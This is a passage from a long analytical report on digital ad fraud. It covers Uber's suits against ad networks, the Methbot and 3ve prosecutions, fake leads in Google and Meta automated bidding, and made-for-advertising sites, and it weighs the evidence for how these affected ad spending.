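The judge had already found the original complaint inadequate on fraudulent concealment. In passages of the order quoted by YouAppi, the judge noted that Uber had not explained how YouAppi would know the click counts were false. The judge also questioned the harm, because even if there were more clicks than users, nobody got paid for a click unless an install followed. Click flooding could have explained the harm, since each unpaid click is a chance to claim a paid install later. But Uber had to show that this had happened, and an excess of clicks does not by itself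 identify any stolen install.

YouAppi also argued that the first case barred the second. Under a rule called claim preclusion, a party may not sue again over a harm that an earlier case has finally resolved. The defence has to show that the claim is the same, that the first case ended in a final judgment, and that the new defendant either took part in that case or had a close enough legal relationship with someone who did. YouAppi said the campaign and the alleged harm were the same in both suits and that the court-approved settlement with Fetch counted as a final judgment. It also said that any duty it owed Uber came from its subcontract with Fetch, and that Uber could have named YouAppi in the first case, as it had named Phunware. The other four networks joined the argument. Uber answered that YouAppi was responsible for its own conduct and that a settlement with one wrongdoer does not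 release the others.

Taptica's owner, Tremor International, settled Uber's lawsuit for $1.7 million in December 2020, a year and a half after Uber filed it. Alliance News' *Tremor To Pay USD1.7 Million To Settle Uber Lawsuit* (2020) reports that Tremor settled to avoid the expense of litigation and that no court had found wrongdoing. The payment is therefore weak evidence of the strength of either side's case.

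### Switching off $100 million

The best-known evidence from Uber comes from turning off its ads. Early in 2017, Uber's ads kept appearing on Breitbart, a right-wing news site, after Uber had asked for them to be removed. Frisch could not tell which network was responsible, so he cut off every network that might be, about 10% of his spending. The number of new riders did not fall. He then made a much larger cut, which he described in a 2020 episode of the podcast Marketing Today, *Historic Ad Fraud at Uber with Kevin Frisch*. He said Uber turned off $100 million of the $150 million it spent each year and "basically saw no change in our number of rider app installs." Installs that had appeared to come from ads now appeared as organic, he said, meaning that no ad got credit for them.

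Uber had given a similar account in court. Its complaint said that Uber was spending millions of dollars a week when it suspended the campaign in March 2017, that total installs then showed "no material drop," and that organic installs rose by nearly as much as paid ones fell. The complaint is quoted in *How could Uber cut its ad spend by $100m*, a blog post from Beacon, a company that sells click-fraud detection.

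Beacon writes that fraud "ate at least $100 million" of Uber's budget, which is more than Frisch said. He gave an annual rate of spending, and $2 million a week comes to about $100 million a year, so he may have been describing how fast Uber was spending the money when he stopped it. Uber paid Fetch less than $100 million over more than two years. The title of another retelling, indi.ca's *How Uber Discovered That 80% of Its Ads Were Useless*, is based on a cut of $120 million, which is larger than the cut in the Frisch quotation it prints.

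The switch-off wasn't a controlled experiment either. Uber did not choose at random who would stop seeing ads, as it would have in a holdout test, so there was no comparable group that still saw them. Uber could only compare installs before and after, during an unusual period for the company. The #DeleteUber protest had begun at the end of January, and Frisch recalled that Uber had just lost "a bunch of riders." Bad publicity should have reduced installs, which makes the steady total more surprising. But people who deleted the app in January and came back in March may have been counted as organic installs, hiding a real loss. Other advertising may also have made up for some of the lost installs, and ads that people saw in February could still produce installs in April.

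"No material drop" could also mean a small drop. If the ads had caused, say, 3% of installs, normal weekly variation could have hidden the loss of those installs.

For coincidence to explain the whole pattern, something else would have had to start bringing in new riders just as the ads stopped, and about as many as the ads had brought in. A simpler explanation is that most of the riders credited to the ads would have come anyway.

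That does not make the ads fraudulent, because an honest network can also get credit for organic installs. It may show ads to people who have already decided to get the app, some of whom tap the ad on their way to the store. If the ads stop, these people still install the app, so paid installs fall and organic ones rise, as they did at Uber. The indi.ca post itself compares Uber with eBay, which stopped some of its search ads and still got much of the traffic it had been paying for, with no fraud involved. Ads that failed to persuade anyone would produce the same pattern if they collected some clicks.

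The evidence for fraud comes from the logs Frisch's team examined afterward. The team found a single device that had clicked on Uber's ads 10,000 times, and apps with more clicks than monthly users. Some records showed people seeing an ad and downloading the app within two seconds, according to Daily Maverick (2021). Neither weak ads nor good targeting would produce records like these. A false placement name, such as the one alleged for *Temple Run 2*, is also hard to explain as an honest mistake.

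Frisch's examples vary in quality, though. In Birmingham's *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem*, he says an app with about 1,000 monthly users had supposedly produced 350,000 installs, then adds that this is "probably an exaggeration." Later in the same interview the figure is 20,000. His team had at first only spot-checked part of the logs, and he gave no estimate of how much of the $100 million went to networks that faked clicks. The switch-off is fair evidence that Uber was paying for riders it would have had anyway, and the logs are fair evidence that some networks faked clicks to claim credit for them, but neither shows how much of the waste was fraud.

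### Methbot and 3ve

Uber's networks allegedly attached fake clicks to real people, while two schemes that US prosecutors made public in November 2018 allegedly had no human audience. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* describes both schemes, and all of its details were allegations at the time.

Methbot ran from September 2014 to December 2016. According to the indictment, Zhukov and four others operated what looked like an advertising network and took payment for placing ads on websites. Instead, they rented more than 1,900 servers in commercial data centers and loaded the ads there, on fake pages that appeared to belong to more than 5,000 real domains.

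The group also disguised its servers as human viewers. Visits from data centers are easy to filter out, so it leased more than 650,000 internet addresses and falsely registered them to make the servers look like home computers. The software used a fake browser, simulated a mouse moving down the page, started videos and stopped them midway, and appeared to be signed in to Facebook. An automated buyer that checked the address, the site's name and the visitor's behavior would have identified the visitor as a person at home on a well-known site.

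A federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Zhukov of wire fraud, money laundering and two related conspiracies after a three-week trial, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Convicted of Defrauding American Companies of Millions of Dollars*. The judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3,827,493, according to the department's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*.

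Prosecutors put the scheme's takings at more than $7 million. A far larger estimate, $3 million to $5 million a day, also circulates, and MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* reports both. Seer Interactive's *Bot Farms, Fraudulent Websites, and Display Advertising* links the daily estimate to White Ops, the security firm that exposed Methbot and sells bot detection. At $3 million a day, the scheme would have earned the prosecutors' total in under three days, yet it ran for more than two years. White Ops may have estimated the value of the ad space on offer at the scheme's peak, and prosecutors may have counted only the payments they could trace. Even so, the daily estimate is a poor guide to what the group earned.

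The other scheme, 3ve, used other people's computers, so it didn't have to disguise servers. Prosecutors alleged that from December 2015 to October 2018 three men had access to more than 1.7 million malware-infected computers in homes and businesses. Hidden browsers on these machines loaded fabricated pages and the ads on them without the owners noticing. *Is This the "3ve" of the Digital Ad Fraud Age?*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the malware spread through fake software updates. The operators also checked whether security companies had flagged any of the infected computers for fraud.

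Businesses paid more than $29 million for ads on 3ve's pages, according to the indictment. That is about $17 for each of the 1.7 million infected computers over almost three years, so the scheme was profitable only because infecting another machine cost almost nothing.

### Facebook's suit against two app developers

In 2019 Facebook sued LionMobi, of Hong Kong, and JediMobi, of Singapore, over fake clicks on ads in their apps. The ads came through Audience Network, which places Facebook's ads in other companies' apps and pays the developers. Facebook alleged that the firms' apps had infected users' phones with malware that imitated people clicking. According to AdExchanger's *Does Audience Network Have a Fraud Problem?*, Facebook had already banned both firms and had refunded the affected advertisers in March.

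Here the developers earned money from the clicks themselves, so they didn't need to wait for an install. Augustine Fou, an independent fraud researcher, told AdExchanger that fake clicks make people appear to have "engaged" with an ad, which causes the advertiser to spend more on the same space. Fou was speaking generally, without figures, and he did not say whether a person or a program raises the spending. Facebook both counted the clicks and ran the software that placed the ads, so the fake clicks could have entered that software's training data.

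### Who or what moved the budgets

At Uber, people steered the spending toward faked installs. Frisch told the podcast that a true install might cost $40, and that a marketer who finds a source at $5 thinks, "oh my God, I'm killing it," rather than suspecting a problem. He said colleagues cared little about waste because the culture was to spend the whole budget. Uber judged them by recorded installs, and the sources with the most fakes looked cheapest. The effect is the same as in the worked example of the human site and the bot-heavy site, with a marketing team in place of the algorithm. Some networks may have used their own bidding software, but Uber's case did not depend on it.

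The Methbot and 3ve cases are more relevant to automated bidding because their operators forged the kinds of details that buying software examines. But software can buy fake views without learning to prefer them. Showing that it learned this preference would require the buyers' bids over time, which prosecutors have no reason to collect because selling fake views is already a crime.

The table puts the four questions from the previous section to each case.

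| Case | Who faked the signal? | Did the fakes enter a bidder's learning data? | Did spending move toward the source? | Did the real outcome fail to follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's networks | Networks and unnamed publishers, according to Uber; those who settled admitted nothing | Not shown; they entered reports that people read | Probably, through staff who favored cheap installs | Largely, judging by the switch-off |
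| Methbot | Zhukov, convicted by a jury, and others who were charged with him | Possible, not shown | Buyers paid over $7 million; no record of how their bids changed | Yes, no person saw the ads |
| 3ve | Three men, according to the indictment | Possible, not shown | Buyers allegedly paid over $29 million; no record of how their bids changed | Yes, if the indictment is right |
| LionMobi and JediMobi | The two developers, according to Facebook | Likely, given Facebook's role, but not shown | Fou says fake clicks have this effect in general | Not measured |

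These cases establish that outsiders forge the signals that learning algorithms use, on a large scale and for profit. None of the cases documents such an algorithm shifting money toward faked events.

### Lists of authorized sellers

Methbot depended on selling ad space on sites it had nothing to do with. In 2017 the IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, introduced a defense called ads.txt. A publisher posts a text file on its site that names every company allowed to sell its ad space. When someone offers space on that site, the buyer's software looks up the seller in the file and can refuse to bid if the name is missing.

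A buyer who made this check would have rejected Methbot's offers for well-known sites, because the real owners would not have listed its network. The defense takes little effort and does not require anyone to decide whether a visitor is human, which Methbot had made difficult. It works only if the real publisher posts a file and the buyer consults it.

But a list of sellers contains no information about visitors, so a publisher that buys bot traffic for its own site can still list itself truthfully. LionMobi and JediMobi allegedly faked clicks inside apps they owned, where they were entitled to sell the space. The false app names in Uber's case would probably have gone undetected too, because they allegedly went into reports about where ads had already run, which a check at the time of bidding does not cover.

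### Takedowns and BADBOX 2.0

In the 3ve case, the FBI took control of 23 internet domains connected with the scheme and its malware, and redirected their traffic so that infected computers could no longer reach the people controlling them. It also searched 89 servers. During the investigation it found another ad-fraud botnet, or network of hijacked devices, and seized eight domains to disrupt it. By the time of the announcement, foreign police had arrested three of the eight defendants in the two cases, and the other five were at large.

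The Justice Department's announcement has no figures for how much fake traffic disappeared as a result. The longer record suggests that a takedown can stop one operation without ending the business. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining botnet*, a history in the trade publication PPC Land, goes back to 2013:

| Botnet | Became public | Reported size | Reported takings or traffic | Who supplied the figures |
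|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | March 2013 | Over 120,000 computers | Over $6 million a month | spider.io, an analytics firm |
| ZeroAccess | December 2013 | Over 2 million computers | $2.7 million a month | Microsoft |
| HyphBot | November 2017 | Over 500,000 internet addresses | Up to 1.5 billion ad requests a day | Adform, an advertising technology firm |
| 3ve | November 2018 | Over 1.7 million computers | Over $29 million in all | US prosecutors |
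| BADBOX 2.0 | FBI notice in June 2025 | 10 million TVs | 5 billion ad requests a week | PPC Land |

The table does not show steady growth. BADBOX 2.0 has by far the most devices, but HyphBot's peak of 1.5 billion requests a day would come to more than 10 billion a week, twice BADBOX 2.0's figure. A request only offers ad space, and many find no buyer. The estimates of money differ even more. Chameleon supposedly earned $50 a month from each computer, while 3ve's total works out at about 50 cents a month from each, although 3ve probably never controlled all 1.7 million machines at once.

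The same method recurs. Microsoft, the FBI and Europol disrupted ZeroAccess in 2013, and less than five years later prosecutors described another network of well over a million infected computers that produced fake ad traffic. BADBOX 2.0 extended the technique to cheap streaming boxes, projectors, car entertainment systems and digital picture frames. These devices send requests from real home connections, so the requests pass the data center checks that Methbot had to get around with false registrations. Rijo reports that the operators also sold use of the devices' home connections, at $13.64 for five gigabytes. Blocking the fake ads would therefore still leave them a reason to keep the devices infected.

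Devices are also being infected earlier. According to the FBI's notice, some of the devices had malware before anyone bought them, and others downloaded it during setup. Seizing a domain can cut such a device off from its operators, but it doesn't remove the malware, and a factory that ships infected devices can replace the lost ones with its next batch.

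## What advertisers and platforms report about fake leads

Advertisers who pay for leads often say they have watched bidding software move money toward faked events, though the court cases don't document this. A lead is a possible customer's contact details, usually left in a form on the advertiser's website. Most complaints concern campaigns in which software chooses where the ads run as well as what to bid. Google's Performance Max spreads one budget across search results, YouTube, Gmail and outside websites, and Meta's Advantage+ can spread one across Facebook, Instagram and other companies' apps.

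### Why a fake form attracts more money than a fake click

If a bidder maximizes conversions, clicks that don't convert lower its bids. In the earlier example, a bidder with 200 past clicks and 4 conversions raised its bid from 4 cents to about 9 after a site sent it 100 clicks and 10 conversions. If the site had instead sent 100 fake clicks and no forms, the estimated conversion rate would have fallen from 2% to 1.3%, and the bid to under 3 cents. Conversions are also much rarer than clicks, so each has more influence on the estimate. One more click that ends in a form would raise this bidder's estimate by about a quarter, while one more that doesn't would lower it by half a percent.

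The publishers with a motive to fake form submissions are the outside sites that share Google's ad revenue. Some belong to its display network, which places banners on websites, and others are "search partners," which show Google's search ads next to their own results. *How To Combat Spam Leads From Google Ads*, a guide from the British agency Bowler Hat, says some sites fake conversions so that Google's software will rate them highly and show more ads there. The guide names no such site and gives no figures. The incentive exists even when an advertiser sets bids by hand, because Google may adjust those bids on partner sites to get a similar cost per conversion to its own search pages, according to its *Search Partner Network (SPN) Announcements*.

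Jakubowski (2016) complained in *Quality Outcomes with Audience Network*, a post for Facebook's outside publishers, that marketers who paid by the click commonly paid the same for an accidental click as for one that ended in a purchase. Bidding on conversions corrects this, but it also makes a fake conversion worth more.

### Roofers, plumbers and search partners

The most detailed recent account is *How to Fix Spam Conversions and Fake Leads in Google Ads* (2025) by Web Eminence, a marketing firm that ran Google ads for a roofing company and a plumbing company in large American cities. Both campaigns looked excellent, with 20% to 30% of clicks converting, until the clients called to say that none of the leads were real.

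Every conversion was a form submission, although most people who need a plumber call one. The forms had names and email addresses but no messages, and some gave dates in the future. Clicks from the same few search phrases, such as "plumber in Glendale California," led to a conversion almost every time. The firm added a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop bots, but the forms kept coming. ClickCease's blocking tool reduced the junk traffic but didn't solve the problem.

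Search partners accounted for nearly half the spending and almost all the suspicious conversions. They supplied nearly 50% of this campaign's impressions, compared with about 5% in most of the firm's other campaigns. When the firm turned search partners off, the conversion rate returned to normal and spam leads fell sharply.

This is good evidence of where the fakes came from. Web Eminence also suspects that partners faked conversions to win more traffic and that Google's software rewarded them for it. But its report doesn't show how spending changed before the switch-off, so partners may have had a large share of it from the start. The firm also doesn't say which bidding strategy the two accounts used.

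Its experience with Performance Max fits the suspicion less well. One client paused a campaign, which stopped the fake leads but also some good ones, so the client turned it back on. After three or four weeks the spam ended by itself. If the bidding had been steadily shifting money toward fake leads, they should have increased. Google may have removed the source, or whoever was filling in the forms may have stopped. A new campaign also has to try many placements before it has much data, so it could buy bad traffic without having learned to prefer it.

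Other practitioners report similar fakes in less detail. The consultant Sam Frost found that about 90% of one New Zealand client's Performance Max leads were fake. Some phone numbers and email addresses didn't work, while others belonged to real people who didn't remember the form. Search Engine Roundtable's *Complaints On Google Ads Search Partners Network Fraud* quotes several marketers with the same problem. One, Harrison Jack Hepp, said a client's campaign had run well with search partners until "tons of spam leads and huge spikes in traffic" suddenly appeared. Because the leads and traffic rose together, we can't tell from his account whether the leads caused the software to buy more traffic.

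### A changed goal on Meta

Two reports on Meta compare results under different goals, which is closer to a test of the software. The first, *How AI Optimization Mistakes Fuel Ad Fraud and Waste Paid Media Budgets* (Cochran, 2025), comes from the agency Silverback Strategies, whose unnamed client had good engagement but flat sales while its campaigns maximized landing page views. It reports that people made up 14% of the traffic under that goal, 75% when the goal was leads, and 88% when it was quality leads.

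The same article reports that nearly 25% of the traffic was non-human under the page-view goal, and that this later fell to 3%. This conflicts with the 14% human share, which implies that 86% was non-human. The 25% matches the non-human share under the lead goal, so it may belong to that stage, though that wouldn't explain the 3%. In all versions, bot traffic fell as the goal became harder to fake. But the client apparently changed goals one after another, and Cochran elsewhere attributes part of the improvement to stronger forms and detection tools, so the new goal may explain only some of it.

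Jon Loomer, who trains advertisers to use Meta, ran a cleaner comparison, a split test that promoted a blog post with three different goals. For the third goal, he defined a "quality visitor" as someone who stayed two minutes and scrolled through at least 70% of the page. The results below combine three of his accounts of the test, *Should Meta Advertisers Ever Use the Audience Network Placement?*, *Split Test* and *Do Not Optimize for Link Clicks or Landing Page Views*.

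| Goal | Budget spent on Audience Network | Cost per quality visitor | Registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link clicks | Nearly all | Over $50 | 0 |
| Landing page views | Nearly all | Over $13 | 0 |
| Quality visitors | None | Just over $1 | 5 |

Five registrations are too few to prove much, but the difference in placement is large. The software spent almost everything in outside apps under the link-click goal, which counted cheap clicks as success, but under the quality goal it spent nothing there and paid more than twice as much per impression.

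Unlike the Google reports, the test shows spending following a misleading signal, but it does not show that anyone faked the signal. In *How to Spot Problematic Meta Ad Placements*, Jon Loomer suspects both fraud and accidents, and recalls once clicking his own ad by mistake while playing a trivia game.

Loomer also doubts that Audience Network causes many bad leads. He argues that people rarely fill in a form by accident, and that software that maximizes conversions will stop using a placement that doesn't produce them. This is a good argument about accidental clicks, but it doesn't cover people who submit fake forms on purpose. Cochran names Audience Network as a target for such people, but doesn't show how many of her client's fake leads came from there.

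### Bad leads from real people

Automated bidding can also produce poor leads when nobody is cheating. In Jon Loomer's *The Master Brief*, Meta's software repeatedly concentrated lead campaigns on people aged 65 and over, who supplied cheap leads of low quality. When he excluded them, spending shifted to people aged 55 to 64, and he lost valuable customers. He then cut bids by 90% for the older group and 20% for the younger one. The older group's share of spending fell from 45% to under 2%.

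Full Stack PPC Dispatch's *PMax*, a newsletter by a Google Ads practitioner, describes Performance Max campaigns for roofing companies that attracted job seekers instead of homeowners. A job seeker who fills in a roofer's quote form creates a conversion without meaning to deceive anyone. These leads came from real people, so a better bot filter would not have removed them.

Weak forms and badly chosen goals add to the problem. In Search Engine Land's *How to reduce low-quality leads from Performance Max campaigns*, the agency manager Laura Schiele says that by default the software finds the cheapest leads it can. She recommends asking about budget or company size in the form and training the software on leads that the sales team has qualified. These changes could reduce leads from both careless people and fakes, so an improvement wouldn't show which was the problem. The dead phone numbers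 and future dates in the roofing and plumbing accounts are better evidence of fakery than a low rate of sales.

### What Google and Meta say about filtering

Google's *About invalid traffic* says that advertisers won't pay for invalid clicks caught before the end of the billing cycle, and that Google will credit them for those found later "when appropriate and possible." Google's filters run after an ad appears, so the visitor behind an invalid click can still reach the advertiser's site and submit a form. Google calls lead quality "a shared effort" and asks advertisers to protect their forms, confirm email addresses and choose goals such as qualified leads.

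Google may refund a click but still count the conversion that followed it. Google says it removes "some" conversions that come from invalid traffic. Google's *Invalid clicks* explains that reports can show more conversions than clicks because Google has removed an invalid click "but the valid conversion remains." Another version of the page says only that the conversion "may not necessarily be" removed. A person whose click looked suspicious might well make a genuine purchase. It is harder to know whether a submitted form is genuine, and Google says its systems can't track what visitors do on a site after clicking.

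Google doesn't say on any of these pages whether it also removes filtered events from the data its bidder learns from. It may well do so, but removing events from an advertiser's reports doesn't guarantee this, because the two sets of data can differ. Google's *About data exclusions* describes a tool that hides conversions from the bidder but leaves them in the reports. The reverse could also happen, with an event removed from the reports but kept in the learning data.

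Advertisers can correct the data themselves. The exclusion tool ignores all clicks in a chosen period for the selected campaigns and devices, which discards good leads along with fakes. Google designed it for faults such as broken tracking and warns against frequent use. Google's *About conversion adjustments* describes a more precise method, which lets advertisers retract individual conversions by order number or by the identifier attached to each click. Google says these retractions affect bidding strategies based on cost per conversion or return on spending.

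Advertisers can un-count spam conversions in Google Ads by retracting them. Bharadwaj, writing for the ad-software vendor Optmyzr, claims otherwise in *How to Protect Smart Bidding From Spam Conversions in Google Ads*. He describes a home-builder campaign that gained about 50 spam conversions, apparently overnight, and says no button can "un-count" them. Google doesn't say how completely retraction reverses what the bidder has already learned, and retraction doesn't recover money spent in the meantime. For hotel ads, the bidder ignores any correction made more than seven days after Google first records the conversion.

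The advertiser also has to identify which leads are fake. Google will investigate suspicious traffic from the past 60 days, but it won't confirm which clicks it judged invalid, because that could help people evade its filters. Google's *Answering Your Top Questions About Performance Max* warns that "AI is only as good as the data you put into it." It also says that choosing a lead-related goal triggers extra protections against invalid traffic, but it doesn't explain how they work.

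It is less clear whether Meta's software stops learning from events once Meta has found them to be fake. Meta's *Audience Network Policy* tells app owners how to avoid accidental clicks, for example by making ads easy to close. *Introducing Limited Spend on Excluded Placements in Marketing API* (2025) describes an option for advertisers to limit a placement to 5% of spending in sales and lead campaigns. This would also limit what a faker there could gain, though Meta still recommends making every placement available. Neither document addresses whether the software keeps learning from known fakes. Loomer believes refunds come too late because fraudulent clicks have already skewed the algorithm, but he is inferring this from outside Meta.

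### Figures from firms that sell protection

Vendors often present the learning loop as established fact. Polygraph says that once its product blocks bots, Google's system "re-trains itself to target real humans." ClickCease's *How to protect Google Search and Performance Max from invalid lead traffic* recommends stopping suspicious clicks before fake leads can "retrain bidding systems." The mechanism is plausible, but both firms profit if advertisers believe it, and neither statement reports a measurement of bids.

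Headline loss estimates are even less useful here. TrafficGuard, another vendor, warns of global ad-fraud losses "projected to exceed US$172 billion." This forecast covers every kind of ad fraud, so it can't show how many leads are fake or how much ad spending they attracted.

Google's own counts of invalid clicks provide a partial check on such figures. *Google Ad Network Invalid Clicks Report* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) summarizes Mike Ryan's analysis of more than 550 million clicks on ads for online stores from the last quarter of 2025. Google had marked nearly one in five display clicks as invalid, but most of these were the general kind, and Ryan assumes they were largely accidents. Among search partners, just over 10% of clicks were marked invalid, and a clear majority of those were the sophisticated kind. On YouTube, Gmail and some other Google services, Google marked almost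 no clicks as the sophisticated kind, which Ryan thought too good to be true.

A single percentage for all advertising would hide these differences. It could also overstate losses, since Google says it doesn't charge for the clicks it filters and that outside tools often flag the same ones. But a count of the clicks Google caught leaves out the ones it missed, and clicks on store ads are weak evidence about fake form submissions. Ryan's results support the complaints about search partners in one respect: the sophisticated kind of invalid click made up the clearest majority there.

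### The missing record of bids

Of the four questions, these reports best answer whether the leads failed to become real customers, because clients called them and found none. The reports also give good reasons to think someone faked the forms. It is much less certain who did, since nobody traced a form to a publisher that earned money from it. The fakes probably entered the bidder's data in at least some accounts, because Google counted them as conversions.

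The reports usually don't show whether spending then moved toward the source of the fake leads. None of the reports on Google campaigns includes a comparison campaign or a record of bids from before the fake leads began. To tell whether the software had changed its bids, an advertiser would need the price and number of clicks for each site, week by week. Total spending on a site isn't enough, because it doubles if a bot clicks twice as often at an unchanged price of 50 cents, even though the software has learned nothing. Spending also doubles if changed bids raise the price to $1 while the number of clicks stays the same.

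Google's reports make such a record hard to put together. Since August 2025 advertisers have been able to see which search partner sites showed their ads, but Google mentions only impression counts for each site, not clicks, costs or conversions. Google also says that advertisers who put at least 5% of their spending into search partners typically see 11% more conversions under strategies that maximize volume, though a network that supplied fake forms could also raise that figure. In January 2026 Google began showing search partners separately in Performance Max reports, so advertisers can now at least compare the partners' total weekly cost with the number of leads that turned out to be real.

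## Log audits of sites built to score well with automated buyers

Ad-buying platforms record the site and price of each ad they buy, and measurement firms record whether the ad appeared on screen. An advertiser with both sets of logs can see where its money went, which most of the advertisers complaining about fake leads could not do. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade group, had both sets matched for 21 of its members.

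ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) covers $123 million of spending on 35.5 billion impressions between September 2022 and January 2023. The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites and apps. Made-for-advertising sites accounted for 21% of impressions and 15% of spending. All 21 advertisers bought ads on such sites, with the share of each advertiser's spending ranging from 0.13% to 42%.

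The ANA's team identified the sites by comparing part of the logs with a list of 4,500 from DeepSee, a web intelligence firm. About 2,200 of these had carried the advertisers' ads, and the largest 500 had received 98% of the money.

The 21 advertisers are not a random sample. Sixty-seven members wanted to take part, but legal and other obstacles kept 46 of them from getting their own logs. Several large buying platforms, including Amazon and The Trade Desk, did not participate.

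The dollar estimates are weaker than the percentages because they assume that every buyer in the world behaves like the average of these 21. The ANA first put worldwide spending on these sites at $13 billion a year, which is 15% of an $88 billion market. In December 2023 it removed about $20 billion spent on internet-connected TV, where such sites don't exist, and lowered its estimate to $10.1 billion. AdExchanger's *MFA Ad Spend Is Increasing. Is AI Slop To Blame?* misreports one of the percentages, saying members spent 21% of their budgets on these sites when 21% was the share of impressions.

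### How a page passes the checks

A made-for-advertising site gets most of its visitors by running sensational ads on social networks or at the foot of news articles. It tries to earn more from each person who clicks than the click cost. Suppose a click costs 6 cents and the site earns $2 per thousand ads it shows. It loses 2 cents if it shows the visitor 20 ads and makes 2 cents if it shows 40. To show each visitor more ads, such sites use slideshows that need a click for every picture and banners that reload every few seconds.

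These pages do well on most measures an automated buyer can check. The ANA found that their ads cost 25% less per impression than ads elsewhere. The shares of impressions and spending imply a discount of about a third, so the two figures probably come from different parts of the data. The study describes their viewability as good. Video ads there play to the end more often than elsewhere, frequently in players that start automatically with the sound off. The text is usually "brand-safe," meaning it contains nothing an advertiser would be embarrassed to appear beside.

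Measurement firms could check viewability for 86% of impressions across the whole study, and 85% of those checked impressions were viewable. Invalid traffic made up 0.78% of impressions, and the rate did not differ meaningfully between made-for-advertising sites and other sites.

Banners that reload every few seconds take advantage of the one-second standard for viewable display ads, because each reload can count as a new viewable ad while one person reads one page. Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads on...* reports that a single article showed one person 2,117 ads for the tax preparer H&R Block in less than an hour. In another case, the supermarket chain Kroger paid about $5.50 to reach one person, the equivalent of $5,491 per thousand people.

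Checking a site by hand can also mislead. According to the ANA, many of these sites remove ads for people who type in the address and show many ads to those who arrive through social media, search engines or paid links. An employee who checks a suspicious site will probably see the version with fewer ads.

A bidder trained on viewable ads would move money toward these sites, while one trained on sales would move it away, much as Meta's software changed placements in Jon Loomer's test. At equal viewability, a 25% discount buys a third more viewable ads for the same money. But the ANA also cites a finding from Jounce Media, a research firm that maintains a list of these sites, that ads there are at least 50% less likely than average to get credit for a sale. The same money would then buy at least about a third fewer credited sales. Jounce's figure depends on attribution, so it doesn't show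 how many sales the ads caused.

The ANA says the good scores make these sites "attractive to DSP bidding algorithms," where DSP stands for demand-side platform. It infers this, since the study doesn't show how bids changed over time. People also chose some of this ad space. In private marketplaces, where sellers deal with invited buyers, made-for-advertising sites received 14% of spending, compared with 19% in open auctions. In announcing the first results, ANA (2023) blamed advertisers who "chase cheap CPMs," or low prices per thousand impressions.

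In *Adtech Is Losing The Plot On Made-For-Arbitrage (MFA) Sites*, the market research firm Forrester argues that bidders would not keep buying these ads unless the ads were meeting the campaign's goals, and that the visitors are present and attentive. Real visitors can buy things, and the ANA accepts that some advertisers who want an immediate response may find the sites worthwhile. But a bidder that measures success by viewable ads would keep buying them even if no visitor bought anything. Forrester acknowledges that a bidder may have the wrong goal but thinks this explanation is less likely. It gives no sales data to settle the question.

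### Real visitors and an engineered score

Nobody saw Methbot's ads, so proof that its visitors were servers would have been enough to reject the traffic. Most visitors to made-for-advertising sites are people, so even a perfect bot filter would let them through. In the ANA study, these sites received more than 20 times the share of spending that went to detected invalid traffic, though the figure for invalid traffic leaves out any bots the filters missed.

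The recorded events are also accurate. The ad loaded and was on screen, and the measurement firm counted it correctly. But the seller designed the page to produce countable events as often and as cheaply as possible, with little regard for whether anyone notices the ads. The sites are therefore a boundary case for the first of the four questions, whether someone faked the signal. Strictly, no one did, but the seller built the page to collect the reward, which sets this case apart from the boat race. Such a seller fits Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial form of Goodhart's law, which does not require forgery.

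Advertisers have a harder time getting their money back from these sites because they asked for viewable ads and received them. Adalytics quotes Jounce's founder, Chris Kane: "It's not fraud, but it's tiptoeing close to fraud." Better detection of fakes won't help much, so advertisers have to change either the measure or the list of sellers they buy from.

A made-for-advertising site is more fragile than a botnet because it has to pay for its human visitors. Once 3ve's operators had infected a computer, another visit cost them almost nothing. In the example above, the site loses its entire profit if the price of its ads falls by a quarter, from $2 to $1.50 per thousand. Buyers can therefore put such a site out of business even if some of them keep buying.

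### Lists and blocks

Advertisers have long used exclusion lists, which name sites where their ads must not appear. The ANA calls these largely ineffective because new sites appear every day and an unlisted site is allowed by default. It recommends inclusion lists, which name the only sites where the software may bid.

Two large companies found that they could advertise on far fewer sites without obvious harm. In 2017 JPMorgan Chase cut the number of sites carrying its ads from 400,000 a month to between 5,000 and 10,000, and the ANA reports that performance did not get worse and prices changed little. General Motors found in 2018 that its ads had run on more than 800,000 web properties, with 99% of impressions on 28,000 of them. It tested lists of 15,000 and 4,000 properties and saw no negative effect on its chosen measures. These results suggest that the dropped sites had added little by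 those measures, which the ANA does not name.

With an inclusion list, a small publisher that nobody has reviewed gets no bids, however good it is. The ANA mentions a compromise in which advertisers spend 95% of their budget on listed sites and 5% on the open market to look for new ones. It also suggests listing 75 to 100 trusted sellers, each with many websites, because few advertisers can review thousands of sites one by one.

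An approved domain can also include bad pages. According to Forrester, Forbes was accused of running a second version of its website at www3.forbes.com, which stretched 700-word articles into 34 slides. Advertisers who thought they were buying space on Forbes.com had ads placed there instead. Five of them said the alternate site accounted for 10% to 28% of the Forbes.com impressions they had bought since 2022. A list that approved "forbes.com" might not have excluded the alternate site. Forbes closed it after inquiries from The Wall Street Journal.

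Ad exchanges can block these sites for all their buyers at once. AdExchanger's *MFA Might Finally Be On Its Way Out* describes how the exchange Equativ removed them from its private deals in 2023 and later from everything it sells. Equativ uses a list that Jounce updates daily. Kane says an exchange that did this two or three years earlier would have taken a "huge revenue hit."

Buyers gave exchanges little reason to accept that loss, as Adalytics founder Krzysztof Franaszek says in AdExchanger's *Adalytics Report Torches Ad Tech For Touting MFA Prevention*. An exchange that drops made-for-advertising sites can offer less reach at higher prices. Without those sites, the average price per impression in the ANA's study would have been about 8% higher, which would look like a failure to a manager judged on that price.

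### From 15% to about 1%

The share of spending on these sites fell quickly in the ANA's later reports. ANA (2024) put it at 6.2% and said the median advertiser's share had fallen from 10% to 1.1%. ANA (2025) reported a median of 0.8% for the second quarter of 2025, and another ANA (2025) release reported a record low of 0.39% for the third quarter. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) reported a rise to 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026.

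| Period | Share | What the figure measures | Advertisers supplying data |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to January 2023 | 15% | Spending in a subset of web data | 21 |
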